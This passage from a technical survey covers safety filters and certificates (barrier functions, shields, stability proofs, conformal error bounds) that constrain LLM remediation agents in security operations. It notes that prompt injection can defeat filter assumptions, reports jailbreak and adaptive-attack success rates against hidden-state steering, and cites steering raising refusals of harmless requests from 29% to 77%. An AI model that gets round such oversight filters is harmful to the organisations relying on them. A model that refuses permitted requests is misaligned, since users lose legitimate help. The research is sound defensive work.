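The Markov assumption is the hardest to check. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state still depended on the previous one for a given pair of present state and action. In the file system, they found no sign of such dependence in the 15 pairs with enough data. When they left out the confirmation predicate, the test flagged four of seven pairs, so it can detect a missing predicate. But it covers only pairs that appear often enough in the logs, and it can miss dependence on earlier events. Baheri and Wei say the test can refute a set of predicates but not certify one. An engineer who adds predicates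 in response to the test also needs fresh logs for the certificate.

Even slight dependence on history can greatly raise the bound on harm. If the true probabilities vary by up to η with the history, the bound over T calls can rise by as much as Tη/2. The largest difference measured in the file system was 0.08, which over ten calls could add 40 percentage points to a budget of five. Chance alone could have produced a difference of 0.20, so the measured difference may be noise. But limiting the increase over ten calls to five points would require η to be no more than 0.01, and the test cannot show that η is that small.

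The safe-stop assumption holds for a file system in which nothing happens once the agent stops, but not for containment, where an intruder keeps working after HALT. A company would then have to estimate the risk of halting in each state, and even the shield that permits only HALT might exceed the budget. The estimates also become unreliable if the live system no longer matches the logs.

### What the filter has to see

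A filter has to identify the system's state, and Zhong and Zhu study what happens when several states produce the same observation. They prove that a filter without memory can keep the system safe only if, for each combination of observation and proposed action, one response is safe in every state consistent with that combination. Suppose a filter detects suspicious traffic from a login server. It must isolate the server if it is infected, but leave it alone if it is healthy and the last one running. No single response is safe in both cases, so the filter needs more information.

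The agent's proposal can supply the missing information. If the agent has read the server's logs and proposes isolation only after finding malware and a second working login server, the filter can use the proposal to determine which case applies. Zhong and Zhu prove that taking the proposal into account never makes the filter's task harder and sometimes makes an impossible task possible. The proof assumes a fixed relation between states and the proposals that can occur in them, but a prompt injection could make the agent propose isolation in other states.

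Discarding the agent's history can also make it impossible to certify a safe agent. A designer might list, for each state, everything the agent could ever propose there. The list omits no proposal, but it forces the filter to handle combinations that never occur. In one of Zhong and Zhu's examples, proposal L is safe only in state 0 and proposal R only in state 1. An agent whose history always leads it to make the safe proposal stays safe, but a filter that ignores the history can certify neither state. The filter in this example cannot refuse a proposal. If it had a safe HALT, it could always protect the system, but without the history it would stop the agent from completing some tasks.

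Zhong and Zhu's experiment shows the same drawback. A language model had to send updates through a filter to whichever back-end system was currently in charge. Zhong and Zhu ran 450 episodes with the full filter and 450 with each of three weakened versions.

| Filter | Updates completed | Completion verified |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 428 of 428 | 428 of 428 |
| Cannot see which system is in charge | 0 of 428 | 0 of 428 |
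| Cannot use every route | 410 of 428 | 410 of 428 |
| Cannot check the effect of an update | 410 of 428 | None |

No version broke a safety rule in these episodes. The filter that had no information about which system was in charge stayed safe by holding back every action. The filter that couldn't check effects received the same acknowledgement whether or not an update had taken effect, so it could neither retry safely nor confirm success. A remediation agent faces the same problem when a patching service replies "accepted", because that reply does not show that the flaw is gone.

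The table leaves out 22 episodes per version, about 5%, in which the model proposed something outside the modelled set. The guarantee doesn't cover these.

### Admitting partial repairs

The shields described so far assume that the system starts inside the safe set, but remediation often starts outside it. Recovery may then take several actions, and a filter that allows only actions that lead directly to a safe state would block the first one.

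Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, designed a filter for this situation and tested it on a simulated power grid with overloaded lines. The filter tries each proposed call on a copy of the simulator and admits it if it passes three tests:

- the tool exists and its settings are within range (ψ₁)
- no line becomes overloaded that was not overloaded before (ψ₂)
- no existing overload grows by more than 5%, apart from a tiny numerical allowance (ψ₃)

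An admitted call gets the verdict PASS if it ends every overload and SAFE_PROGRESS if some overloads remain. After a FAIL, the agent may propose a different call.

A single score for the whole grid would be simpler, but it can improve while one line gets worse. If an action changes the overloads on two lines from 10 each to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 although one overload has nearly doubled. Zhou and colleagues prove that every single score has this weakness. Their proof takes two states, each better than the other in one respect. Any score must rank one at least as high as the other, so a filter based on the score allows a move in at least one direction, and a move in either direction makes something worse. A remediation agent that adds up the harm to all services could make the same mistake, for instance by disrupting the login service to repair several minor ones.

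The agent, a 14-billion-parameter language model, had up to eight steps to clear the overloads.

| What the filter admits | Recoveries in three chosen scenarios | Recoveries in all 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Only actions that end every overload | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Actions that raise the total overload by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| Actions that create no new overload (ψ₁ and ψ₂) | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
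| Actions that pass all three tests | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The total score looks weaker in the three chosen scenarios than over the full set, where it led to recovery in 80% of runs. Nearly all of SiLR's advantage in recovery comes from the ban on new overloads, but the limit on existing overloads matters more for safety. In a stress test with two kinds of limit, a filter without the limit on existing overloads admitted 63.2% of 42,410 unsafe actions, while SiLR admitted none.

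SiLR's guarantee is weaker than a barrier condition that also holds outside the safe set, which would require each overload to shrink. SiLR lets an overload grow by 5% per step, which compounds to 48% over eight steps. Its guarantee also holds only if the live system does exactly what the copy did. This was true in the tests because both were the same simulator, but a digital twin of a company network would not be exact.

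### Stability is a different promise

The closest of these systems to real security work comes with a certificate of stability, not safety. A stability certificate describes where a system settles. Engineers usually prove it with a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the desired resting point, positive elsewhere, and falls as the system moves. *Input-to-state stability* extends the idea to a system under disturbance:

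distance from the target ≤ a term that fades with time + a term set by the largest disturbance

According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), adding a language model to a control loop with this property does not destabilise the loop if the model's errors are bounded. The system then settles near its target instead of exactly on it.

*Stable Agentic Control* (2026) applies this theory to *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) products, which detect and block suspicious activity on individual machines. A language model chooses the product's settings from a finite catalogue, while conventional programs calculate the attacker's best reply and update the estimate of the network's state. The proof assistant Lean checked the stability proof, which covers any model and any attacker limited to the catalogues. The paper reports tests on 282 attack graphs, which map the routes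 an intruder could take through real companies' networks. When Claude Sonnet 4 chose the settings, the attacker's expected gain was 59% lower than with a simple fixed method. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 chose worse settings, but always from the catalogue.

Based on this research, the security company Horizon3 (2026) announced that its product can now adjust EDR settings autonomously, "with no risk of regression". The certificate does not guarantee that legitimate work continues. Safety is also separate from stability, since a system can exceed a limit before settling in a good state, or stay within its limits without ever settling.

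| Guarantee | Example for the fleet | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | At least 80 servers are in service at every step | The agent never finishes the repair |
| Probabilistic bound | With 95% confidence, the chance of permanent data loss in one task is at most 5% | Some tasks lose data |
| Stability certificate | Infections fall towards zero, and a new attack raises them only by a limited amount | The agent isolates 25 servers at once on the way |

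A shield with known outcomes gives the same kind of guarantee as a barrier function. All three guarantees cover only what the model of the system includes, and a later trial showed how much the model can leave out. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) adapted the agent from *Stable Agentic Control*, which they also worked on, to Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial EDR product. They ran it on a lab network of eight machines against Horizon3's automated attacker.

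Before each change, a gate checked that the new settings were in the catalogue, that they did not raise the attacker's expected gain, and that their combined cost stayed within a budget. The costs reflected Microsoft's advice to observe a rule for 30 days before enforcing it. The budget allowed the agent to enforce at most two untested rules per round.

In eight trials with two language models, the agents' rules accounted for 51 of 4,758 recorded blocks. The rest came from Defender's own autonomous response, which the agents did not control. Defender reports repeated blocks by the agents' rules at most once an hour for each process, so the true number is probably higher than 51. Between two baseline tests two days apart, the number of blocks by Defender's autonomous response rose from 111 to 991, although nobody had changed its settings. One of the agents' rules, meant to stop the theft of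 passwords from memory, fired mostly on ordinary Windows processes.

The Lyapunov function in this trial gave equal weight to the attacker's expected gain and the defender's confidence. Neither term measures interruptions to legitimate work, which only the budget limits, and it does so indirectly. A barrier on the number of working machines would limit those interruptions directly, but the model of the system's dynamics would have to include Defender's autonomous response.

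### Barriers inside the language model

Some researchers apply a control barrier function to the language model itself. As a model writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, the *hidden state* z. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, train a neural network b(z) to be positive for hidden states from harmless answers and negative for those from harmful ones. Their method, BarrierSteer, then treats b as a safety margin. When b is negative, it replaces the model's latest change in z with the nearest change u that satisfies

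∇b(z)·u + αb(z) ≥ 0

This is the same quadratic program used for physical systems, and a formula gives its solution. The dynamics are dz/dt = u, which assumes that the hidden state moves exactly as the filter directs. When there are several kinds of harm, BarrierSteer combines their margins into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest margin. Under these local assumptions, Tran and colleagues prove that the correction meets the barrier condition and pushes an unsafe hidden state back towards the safe set.

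In tests on four language models, the defense reduced the average success rate of nine known methods for provoking harmful answers to between zero and 1.3%. All nine methods had also supplied training data. An attack that adapts to the defended model succeeded in 1.6% of attempts on Llama2-7B but 53% on Gemma-2-9B.

Stronger steering also makes the model less useful. Because b is negative when the filter acts, a larger α requires a faster return to the safe set. Increasing α from 0.01 to 1 on the smallest model raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 29% to 77% and lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 56% to 38%.

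Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to hidden states, not the text the model produces, and that it depends on b having learned the right boundary. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) strengthen the mathematics by keeping a minimum distance from the boundary. Their proof covers an idealised model that changes continuously and a score for toxic language, and they expressly exclude the behaviour of deployed language models.

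Neither method can bound what a command does to a network. Suppose a remediation agent receives an alert about one server and writes a command to isolate it. If the prompt doesn't say how many servers are in service, the hidden states are the same whether the number is 96 or 80, so b has the same value too, even though the command breaks the company's limit only when the number is 80. Including the count in the prompt would let the hidden states differ, but b would still have to learn the limit from examples, and the count could be out of date by the time the command ran. A filter between the agent and the network can read the current count and test the command against it.

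## What happens when the model of the system is wrong

A filter that reads the current server count still has to predict how a command will change that count, and a wrong prediction can lead it to approve actions that break the limit. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) lists modelling errors and limits on actions among the main obstacles to finding valid barrier functions. If the effect of modelling errors on the margin has a known maximum, the filter can still guarantee a maximum size for any resulting breach.

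### How far the margin can fall

Write the true dynamics as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + e(x, u)

where f and g are the filter's model and e is everything the model gets wrong. The margin then changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h·f + ∇h·g u + ∇h·e

The filter keeps the sum of the first two terms at −αh or above, but it has no information about the last. If the error never lowers dh/dt by more than d, then

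dh/dt ≥ −αh − d

Now let y = h + d/α. Since d/α is constant, y changes at the same rate as h, and −αh − d equals −αy. Therefore dy/dt ≥ −αy, which is the ordinary barrier condition for y. A system that starts with h at zero or above keeps y at zero or above, so

h ≥ −d/α

Suppose one server crashes every hour and the model omits these crashes. With α = 0.25 per hour, the margin can fall to −1/0.25 = −4, or 76 servers in service. At that level, the agent must return one server to service per hour, which exactly offsets the crashes.

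### An infection that spreads faster than the model predicts

In the infection model, suppose the true infection rate β is 0.6 per hour while the filter assumes 0.5. The agent can clean as fast as the filter asks, and it always does the minimum:

u = 0.5(1 − I) − 0.1 − α(0.1 − I)/I

Substituting this into the true dynamics, dI/dt = 0.6·I(1 − I) − (0.1 + u)I, gives

dI/dt = 0.1·I(1 − I) − α(I − 0.1)

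The first term is the infections that the model leaves out, and the second is the filter's correction. The infected share settles where they are equal:

0.1·I(1 − I) = α(I − 0.1)

With α = 1 per hour, this rearranges to I² + 9I − 1 = 0, so I = (−9 + √85)/2, or 11.0%. With α = 0.1, the equation reduces to I² = 0.1, so the infection settles at 31.6%, more than three times the limit.

The omitted term 0.1·I(1 − I) is at most 0.025, which it reaches at I = 0.5. Setting d = 0.025 gives the guaranteed ceiling in the table.

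| α, per hour | Share at which the filter first demands cleaning | Share at which the infection settles | Ceiling from −d/α | Cleaning rate demanded at 12% infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 31.6% | 35% | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 4.0% | 15.1% | 20% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 7.3% | 11.0% | 12.5% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 9.7% | 10.1% | 10.25% | 2.01 |

A small α makes the filter act early but respond weakly once the infection has passed the limit. It also doesn't reduce the agent's work, since the agent cleans 9.8 of the 100 machines per hour at 31.6% infected, compared with 4.8 at 11.0%.

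A large α in the filter works only if the agent can clean fast enough. At 12% infected, α = 10 requires 24 cleanings per hour. If the agent could clean at a rate of at most 0.35, the infection would settle at 25% with either α = 1 or α = 10, because the cleaning limit would determine the outcome.

The filter also needs fresh data when α is large. If it works from counts that are τ hours old, a small deviation z from the resting level roughly follows dz/dt = −αz(t − τ). Solutions to this equation oscillate with growing amplitude when ατ exceeds π/2. With the 20-minute planning time of Gao and colleagues' agent, this happens when α exceeds about 4.7 per hour. The agent would then alternate between cleaning too few machines and taking too many out of service.

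### Input-to-state safety

The −d/α bound is a special case of *input-to-state safety*. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) calls a set input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set remains forward invariant under every disturbance up to some size. The enlargement depends on the largest disturbance and shrinks to zero with it. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) credits Romdlony and Jayawardhana with adapting the idea from input-to-state stability. When α is a function of h instead of a constant, the lowest guaranteed margin is the h at which α(h) = −d.

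A controller can be safe under a perfect model without having this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example of

dx/dt = −x + x²u, with the limit x ≤ 2

Doing nothing (u = 0) is safe, because x then shrinks towards zero. But if a disturbance adds 1 to the action when x = 2, x grows at the rate −2 + 4 = 2 and keeps growing. The disturbance is bounded, but its effect on the margin is x² times as large, so no constant d bounds that effect for all x. The controller u = −x² pushes back harder as x grows, so the same disturbance can raise x to 2.25 at most.

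Xu and colleagues proved a general result in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. They define a function V that is zero inside the safe set and equals −h outside it. If the barrier condition also holds outside the set, V falls whenever it is positive, so it is a Lyapunov function and the safe set attracts the system. Known results about attracting sets then cover two kinds of error:

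- If the error shrinks to zero as the system approaches the safe set from outside, and is small enough on the way, the original set stays invariant and still attracts the system.
- If the error persists at the edge but stays below some constant, a larger set attracts the system, and its size grows with the error.

The model's infection rate is still wrong at the edge, where exactly 10% of machines are infected. Among 100 machines, the model underestimates new infections by 0.9 per hour. The theorem proves that suitable constants exist but does not give their values, so a designer still needs a figure such as d.

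Kolathaya and Ames point out that, before these results, engineers commonly left a buffer inside the limit but had no way to calculate its size. In the infection example, the company would need a buffer of 0.9%/α, with α per hour, to make the infection settle at 10% despite the wrong β. It would therefore have to enforce a limit of 9.1% for α = 1, 6.4% for α = 0.25, and only 1% for α = 0.1. *ORN-CBF* (2025) describes hardware tests of a learned barrier on a ground robot, in which model mismatch and sensor noise sometimes pushed the barrier value slightly below zero, but a small buffer prevented collisions.

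### Planning for the worst error

A *robust* control barrier function builds the allowance into the condition itself:

∇h·f + ∇h·g u ≥ −αh + d

The true rate dh/dt is then at least −αh + d − d = −αh, so the original limit holds. The designer must know in advance a d that is valid for every state the system may reach and every action it may take. If the designer knows only that the size of e is at most r, d is r times the length of the gradient ∇h.

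For an agent that acts in steps, the filter subtracts the largest possible loss from the predicted margin before testing it. If isolating one server can stop four others, as in the earlier example, the filter must count each isolation as the loss of five servers. At γ = 0.25, it would permit one isolation when 100 servers are in service and none when 96 are. A designer who knew which servers have dependents could apply the larger count only to those servers.

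In the infection example, allowing for an error of 0.1 in β has the same effect as assuming β = 0.6. The agent then needs a cleaning rate of 0.44 per hour at the limit instead of 0.35. If β is really 0.5, this margin holds the infection at 9.2% with α = 1 and at 5.1% with α = 0.1.

*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes an error bound calculated from the set of parameter values that are still possible. It calls this bound conservative because it depends only on that set. Even if the true parameter is close to the estimate, the filter must allow for the possible value farthest from it.

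Too much caution can leave no permitted action. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, study a condition with an adjustable allowance:

∇h·f + a·u ≥ −α(h) + ‖a‖²/ε(h)

Here a = ∇h·g, as before, and ε is a positive function that does not decrease as the margin grows, so the filter can be most cautious near the limit and less cautious further inside. Li and colleagues prove that a permitted action exists exactly when the strongest available action exceeds the ordinary condition by at least the allowance. In the infection example, an agent that can clean at 0.35 per hour only just meets the ordinary condition at the 10% limit, so it cannot allow for any error. An agent that can clean at 0.5 per hour could hold the limit for any β up to 0.67.

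### Two allowances in a simulated epidemic

Samadi and colleagues simulate three connected populations to compare two ways of choosing d. Each population has an internal infection rate of 0.55, a rate of 0.45 from each neighbour and a natural recovery rate of 0.3. The infection limits are 45%, 35% and 40%, and the outbreak starts with 10% of the first population infected.

Samadi and colleagues first use a constant allowance of 0.15. They then use 0.15/√(x + 0.01), where x is the infected share, because small outbreaks are hard to measure. If case counts vary randomly, their relative error grows in proportion to 1/√x as x shrinks. They tested each allowance with a different form of random noise, and the noise in the second case also grew at low infection levels.

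| | Constant allowance | Allowance that grows at low infection |
|---|---|---|
| Highest infection, limit 45% | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Highest infection, limit 35% | 32.9% | 31.9% |
| Highest infection, limit 40% | 39.6% | 39.1% |
| Total control effort | 3.31 | 4.86 |

The second allowance left an average gap of 2.3 percentage points below the limits, compared with 1.6 for the constant allowance, and used 47% more effort. It was also larger than 0.15 at every infection level in the test, so the comparison does not show whether its shape helped or only its size. At zero infection, the second allowance reaches 1.5 and cleaning has no effect, so the condition can hold only if α times the limit is at least 1.5. For the 40% limit, α must be at least 3.75.

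The simulations also fall outside the conditions of the proof. The robust condition adds d divided by the infection limit to the effort that each population may need. With the constant allowance, the three populations would therefore need maximum efforts of about 0.75, 1.20 and 0.95, but their actual maximums were 0.55, 0.77 and 0.41. Two of the populations reached their maximum during the run. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so about 88% of the random values exceeded the assumed bound of 0.15 in absolute value.

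The infections probably stayed within their limits because the simulation drew new noise 10,000 times per unit of time, so most of it cancelled out. A persistent error, such as a wrong infection rate, would not cancel out. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an allowance of 0.15 protects against persistent errors of that size.

### Learning the error and its bound

If nobody can supply d, a program can estimate the error from data and calculate how far off the estimate may be. A common method is *conformal prediction*, in which the program records the prediction errors in n past cases and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a confidence level c, the bound is the error at position c(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 records and 90% confidence, that is the 90th smallest error. The next error has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than this bound if the new case comes from the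 same source as the old ones.

This method needs records of past cases but no formula for the error. At 99% confidence, it gives no finite bound with fewer than 99 cases, and at 99.9% it needs at least 999. Companies rarely have that many comparable security incidents.

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, tested a learned error bound on a 38-gram quadrotor. The system ran three processes at different speeds:

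1. About twice a second, it retrained a neural network to predict the difference between the drone's real motion and a simple model.
2. Ten times a second, it recalculated a conformal bound on the network's error from fresh data, giving recent errors more weight.
3. A hundred times a second, the filter chose the action closest to the desired one that met the barrier condition for every error within the bound.

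Pan and colleagues flew a drone in a figure-eight for 150 seconds in a 7.6 m/s wind from three fans. The drone had to stay one metre from two obstacles. They set the confidence level at 90% and averaged the results over five flights. The filter was more conservative when the network predicted badly and became less so as the predictions improved.

| Filter | Time spent too close | Average distance to obstacle |
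|---|---|---|
| Worst-case allowance | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive, with a fixed formula for the error | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Learned in flight, first training after 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Learned in flight, first training after 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Learned before the flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Learned before the flight, with a second round of training | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

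The learned filters let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the worst-case filter did and were far safer than the adaptive one. They were not completely safe, although according to the paper the version trained before the flight stayed safe throughout. The filter that learned from only four seconds of data let the drone come up to about 12 cm inside the one-metre limit.

The 90% confidence applies to each error prediction, not to a whole flight of 15,000 filter decisions. A remediation agent's designers would need a bound on the largest error in an entire incident, so each incident would supply only one record.

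The hardware test also used an approximate bound. The true error isn't directly observable, so the program estimated it from successive positions and speeds. Pan and colleagues prove a bound that avoids this approximation, but it requires known limits on how sharply the true error can change from one state to another. They tested it in simulation, with a disturbance that alternately pulled the robot towards an obstacle and pushed it away. The robot's average distance from the obstacle was 2.62 metres with the proven bound, 1.59 metres with the worst-case filter and 0.36 metres with the approximate bound. The proven bound was therefore more cautious than the worst-case filter it was meant to improve on.

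### Random disturbances

Some disturbances have no useful maximum. All the servers in a fleet could crash in the same hour, so allowing for the worst case would stop the agent from isolating any server. A probabilistic barrier usually applies the barrier condition to the expected next margin and then limits the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps.

Suppose an agent has left 85 servers in service, five more than the minimum. Each has a 1% chance of crashing in any hour, independently of the others, and restarts before the next hour. The chance that more than five crash in the same hour is about 0.02%. The chance of at least one such hour is 0.5% over a day, but 86% over a year. The guarantee therefore has to be for a specified period. More randomness also requires more spare servers. If the chance of a crash were 2%, the company would need eight to keep the hourly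 risk as low.

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the assumptions such a calculation needs. One version requires a firm limit on how far the next margin can differ from its expected value. Another instead limits the variance and the probability of extreme values. If the barrier is learned, its safe set must also lie entirely within the real safe set.

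The riskiest assumption about server crashes is that they are independent of each other. A faulty update can stop 30 machines at once, and a record of separate crashes would give almost no warning of this.

### The error bound is also a model

All these methods replace an assumption about the dynamics with an assumption about the error. Nobody has verified the new assumption either, so the methods may only move the problem. But a bound on the error is arguably easier to test than a full model, because it is often a single number and one larger error refutes it. A long record without such an error still does not prove the bound, especially if the filter changes which errors occur.

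Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, show that a robust filter can make a safe system unsafe when its error bound comes from runs under a different controller. In their example, the state x must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that a positive action raises x, but it actually lowers x. They first run a controller that always applies an action of −0.3, under which x grows and every run is safe. From these runs they calculate an error bound of about 1.34 at 90% confidence and give it to the filter. To compensate for the possible error, the filter applies a strong positive action, which lowers x, and every run leaves the safe set.

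A larger allowance would make the filter apply a stronger correction in the wrong direction. The same error could occur in a remediation filter if its model predicted that restarts restore capacity when each restart actually overloaded the remaining servers.

Their remedy is to update the bound in rounds:

1. Run the system with the current allowance r and record the largest model error in each run.
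2. Calculate the conformal bound q from these errors.
3. Choose a new allowance r′ that satisfies r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|, and repeat.

The constant κ limits how much the largest error can rise when the allowance changes by one unit. The extra term covers errors that the old filter did not cause but the new one may. The guarantee applies from the second round, because the first allowance is a guess.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze of 17 obstacles, with 200 runs per round to calculate the bound and 500 to check it. The bound was supposed to cover the largest error in at least 90% of runs. It did so in 66.8% of runs when calculated once, 87.2% when recalculated every round without the extra term, and 99.8% with the full method. The robot hit nothing in any of the three cases, so the test shows that ordinary bounds can fall short of the 90% target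 but not that this led to accidents.

The objection still applies to κ, which depends on how sharply the true system responds to changes in state and action. The calculated value of κ grows exponentially with the length of a run. Designers can estimate it from data instead, but this adds a further chance of error. A company would also have to collect its 200 runs per round somewhere safe, most likely on a digital twin. The resulting bound would cover the difference between the filter's model and the twin, so the company would also need a bound on the difference between the twin and the live network.

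## Changing environments, unreliable sensors and attackers

A filter can fail because the network's dynamics have changed since the designers measured them (*drift*), because the server counts it reads are wrong, or because an attacker deliberately causes either problem. The filter needs both an accurate count and an up-to-date model of the infection, since neither can make up for errors in the other. Unlike a random fault, an attacker can also wait until the filter has little margin left. Researchers have tested the remedies in simulations of robots, drones, power grids and epidemics.

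### When an infection starts to spread faster

In the infection model, holding the infected share at a limit L takes a cleaning rate of at least β(1 − L) − δ, where β is the infection rate and δ, the natural recovery rate, is 0.1 per hour. Suppose the agent can clean at a rate of up to 0.5 per hour. With β = 0.5, it needs at most 0.4, so it can hold any limit. Then a new version of the malware raises β to 0.8. The agent can now hold a limit only if

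0.8(1 − L) − 0.1 ≤ 0.5

which means that L must be at least 25%.

A company with a 10% limit would now need a cleaning rate of 0.62 at the limit, but a filter built for β = 0.5 requires only 0.35. With α = 1 per hour, the filter makes the agent clean at full speed once about 12% of the machines are infected, and the infection settles at 25%. Even if the filter were updated with the new β at once, the infection would pass the limit, only later. If 5% of the machines were infected when β changed, and the agent cleaned at full speed from then on, the infection would pass 10% after about five hours. The company could use those hours to add cleaning capacity or block enough traffic to bring β down to 0.66.

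Noticing the change also takes time. With ten of 100 machines infected, the model predicts 4.5 new infections per hour at the old rate and 7.2 at the new one. If infections occur independently, about one hour in six would have seven or more even at the old rate. Over four hours, the expected totals are 18 and 29, and the total at the old rate typically varies by about four, so the difference is much clearer.

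### Filters that adapt while they run

An *adaptive* control barrier function updates its estimate of an unknown parameter as the system runs. Taylor and Ames developed the idea in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) from older methods for stabilising a system, which let the state move far from its target while the estimate improves. The state must never cross a safety limit, even while the estimate is improving, so they had to assume a bound on the estimate's initial error.

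*Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) points out that the 2019 condition never lets the margin shrink. Taylor and Ames's remedy was to adapt only near the edge of the safe set, but this can make the controller switch rapidly on and off. The 2020 version lets the margin shrink down to a small buffer.

The infection model shows how it works. Let β̂ be the estimate of β, let e = β̂ − β be its error, and let E be the largest error possible. The filter raises the estimate at the rate

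dβ̂/dt = Γ·I(1 − I)

where Γ is the *adaptation gain*. Now define H = h − e²/(2Γ), which is the safety margin minus a charge for the estimation error. If β is constant, then

dH/dt = −βI(1 − I) + (δ + u)I − e·I(1 − I) = −β̂I(1 − I) + (δ + u)I

The true rate β cancels out, because β + e = β̂. The filter can therefore control how H changes without knowing β. It enforces

−β̂I(1 − I) + (δ + u)I ≥ −α(h − E²/(2Γ))

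Since e² is at most E², this guarantees dH/dt ≥ −αH, so H stays at zero or above if it starts there. The margin h is never smaller than H, so the infection stays within its limit. To be sure H starts at zero or above, the designer needs an initial margin of at least E²/(2Γ).

A smaller buffer requires faster adaptation. If β lies between 0.5 and 0.8, E is 0.3. A buffer of one percentage point then requires Γ = 4.5, and at 9% infected the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in about 50 minutes. A buffer of five points needs only Γ = 0.9, and at 5% infected the same rise takes seven hours. Lopez and colleagues warn that fast adaptation has well-known drawbacks. For a remediation agent, one drawback would be sensitivity to false alarms. At Γ = 4.5, alerts that wrongly showed 30% of the machines infected would push the estimate to its maximum in about 20 minutes.

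In this example the estimate can only rise, because I(1 − I) is never negative. The filter eventually uses β = 0.8, whether or not the infection spreads that fast. This kind of adaptation keeps the system safe but may not find the true rate.

The proof also assumes that β is constant. If β rises by v per hour while the estimate lags, H falls by up to Ev/Γ per hour more than the filter accounts for, and the −d/α bound for a fixed model error applies. With v = 0.1 and α = 1, the infection could exceed its limit by 0.7 percentage points at Γ = 4.5 and by 3.3 points at Γ = 0.9. These figures hold only while β is at most 0.8 and the agent can clean as fast as the filter requires, which an agent limited to 0.5 per hour could not do.

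Later methods change how the filter adapts. *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (2022) raises the gain when changes in the estimate threaten the safe set and otherwise keeps it steady or lowers it. *A Fixed-Time Stable Adaptation Law for Safety-Critical Control under Parametric Uncertainty* (2020) shrinks the error bound to zero by a fixed deadline, after which the filter treats its estimate as exact and has no margin for error if the parameter changes.

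Some adaptive methods can estimate a system's parameters only if the system moves enough. For example, they can't estimate β from a network with no infections. Two recent methods avoid this requirement. Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, prove that their method also adds almost no unnecessary caution. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) links the parameter estimate directly to the safety margin and proves that the filter permits every action a worst-case filter would permit.

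*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptation to filters that simulate a fallback. The filter runs the simulation with the estimated parameters and tightens the limits to cover the remaining error. The proof accounts for limits on actions and for uncertainty about how strongly an action works, which would suit a cleaning tool with an unknown success rate.

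### When a certificate needs renewal

A safety certificate is a proof that a filter can keep a particular model of the system inside a particular safe set. Adaptation can extend a certificate to a range of parameter values, but some changes require a new certificate.

Lopez and colleagues also use data to narrow the range through *set membership identification*, which keeps only the parameter values consistent with every measurement so far. They prove that the system stays safe as the range shrinks, which is reasonable for a parameter that never changes. If the parameter drifts, however, the range can shrink around the wrong value. Suppose earlier data have narrowed β to between 0.45 and 0.55. The true rate then rises to 0.6, and new measurements, accurate to within 0.1, allow anything from 0.5 to 0.7. Combining the two ranges leaves 0.50 to 0.55, which is narrower than before and excludes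 the true rate. The error becomes detectable only when β passes 0.65 and the ranges no longer overlap. A designer who expects drift would have to discard old measurements, but that widens the range again, which the proof does not cover.

| Change | Why adaptation is not enough |
|---|---|
| The infection rate leaves the assumed range | The proof covers only rates inside it |
| Holding the limit takes more cleaning than the agent can do | A better estimate adds no capacity |
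| A service starts to depend on another, or the agent gains a new tool | The model has no term for the new effect |
| The company replaces a detector | The same count now implies a different number of infections |
| No parameter value fits the recent data | The model has the wrong form, or the data are false |

A company can't rely on its own change records to catch all of these. In Prinos and Brush's trial, Microsoft Defender began to block far more activity even though nobody had changed its settings. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* limits its guarantee to a fixed number of steps. As a similar precaution, a company could let each certificate expire unless a new test of the model renewed it. Between expiry and renewal, the agent would need approval for each action or a fallback that doesn't depend on the outdated model.

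### Missed infections and late reports

Suppose the detector finds only 70% of infected machines at any moment. If the agent holds the measured share of infected machines at 10%, the true share is 0.10/0.70, or about 14.3%. To hold the true share at 10%, the agent must hold the measured share at 7%.

A filter that treats the measured share as the true one also underestimates how many machines the hidden infections will attack, so it requires too little cleaning. With β = 0.5 and α = 1 per hour, the measured share settles at 11.3% and the true share at 16.1%.

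Dividing by the detection rate solves the problem only if the rate is known. If the rate could be as low as 50%, a cautious designer would have to hold the measured share at 5%. New malware can lower the rate without visibly changing the alerts.

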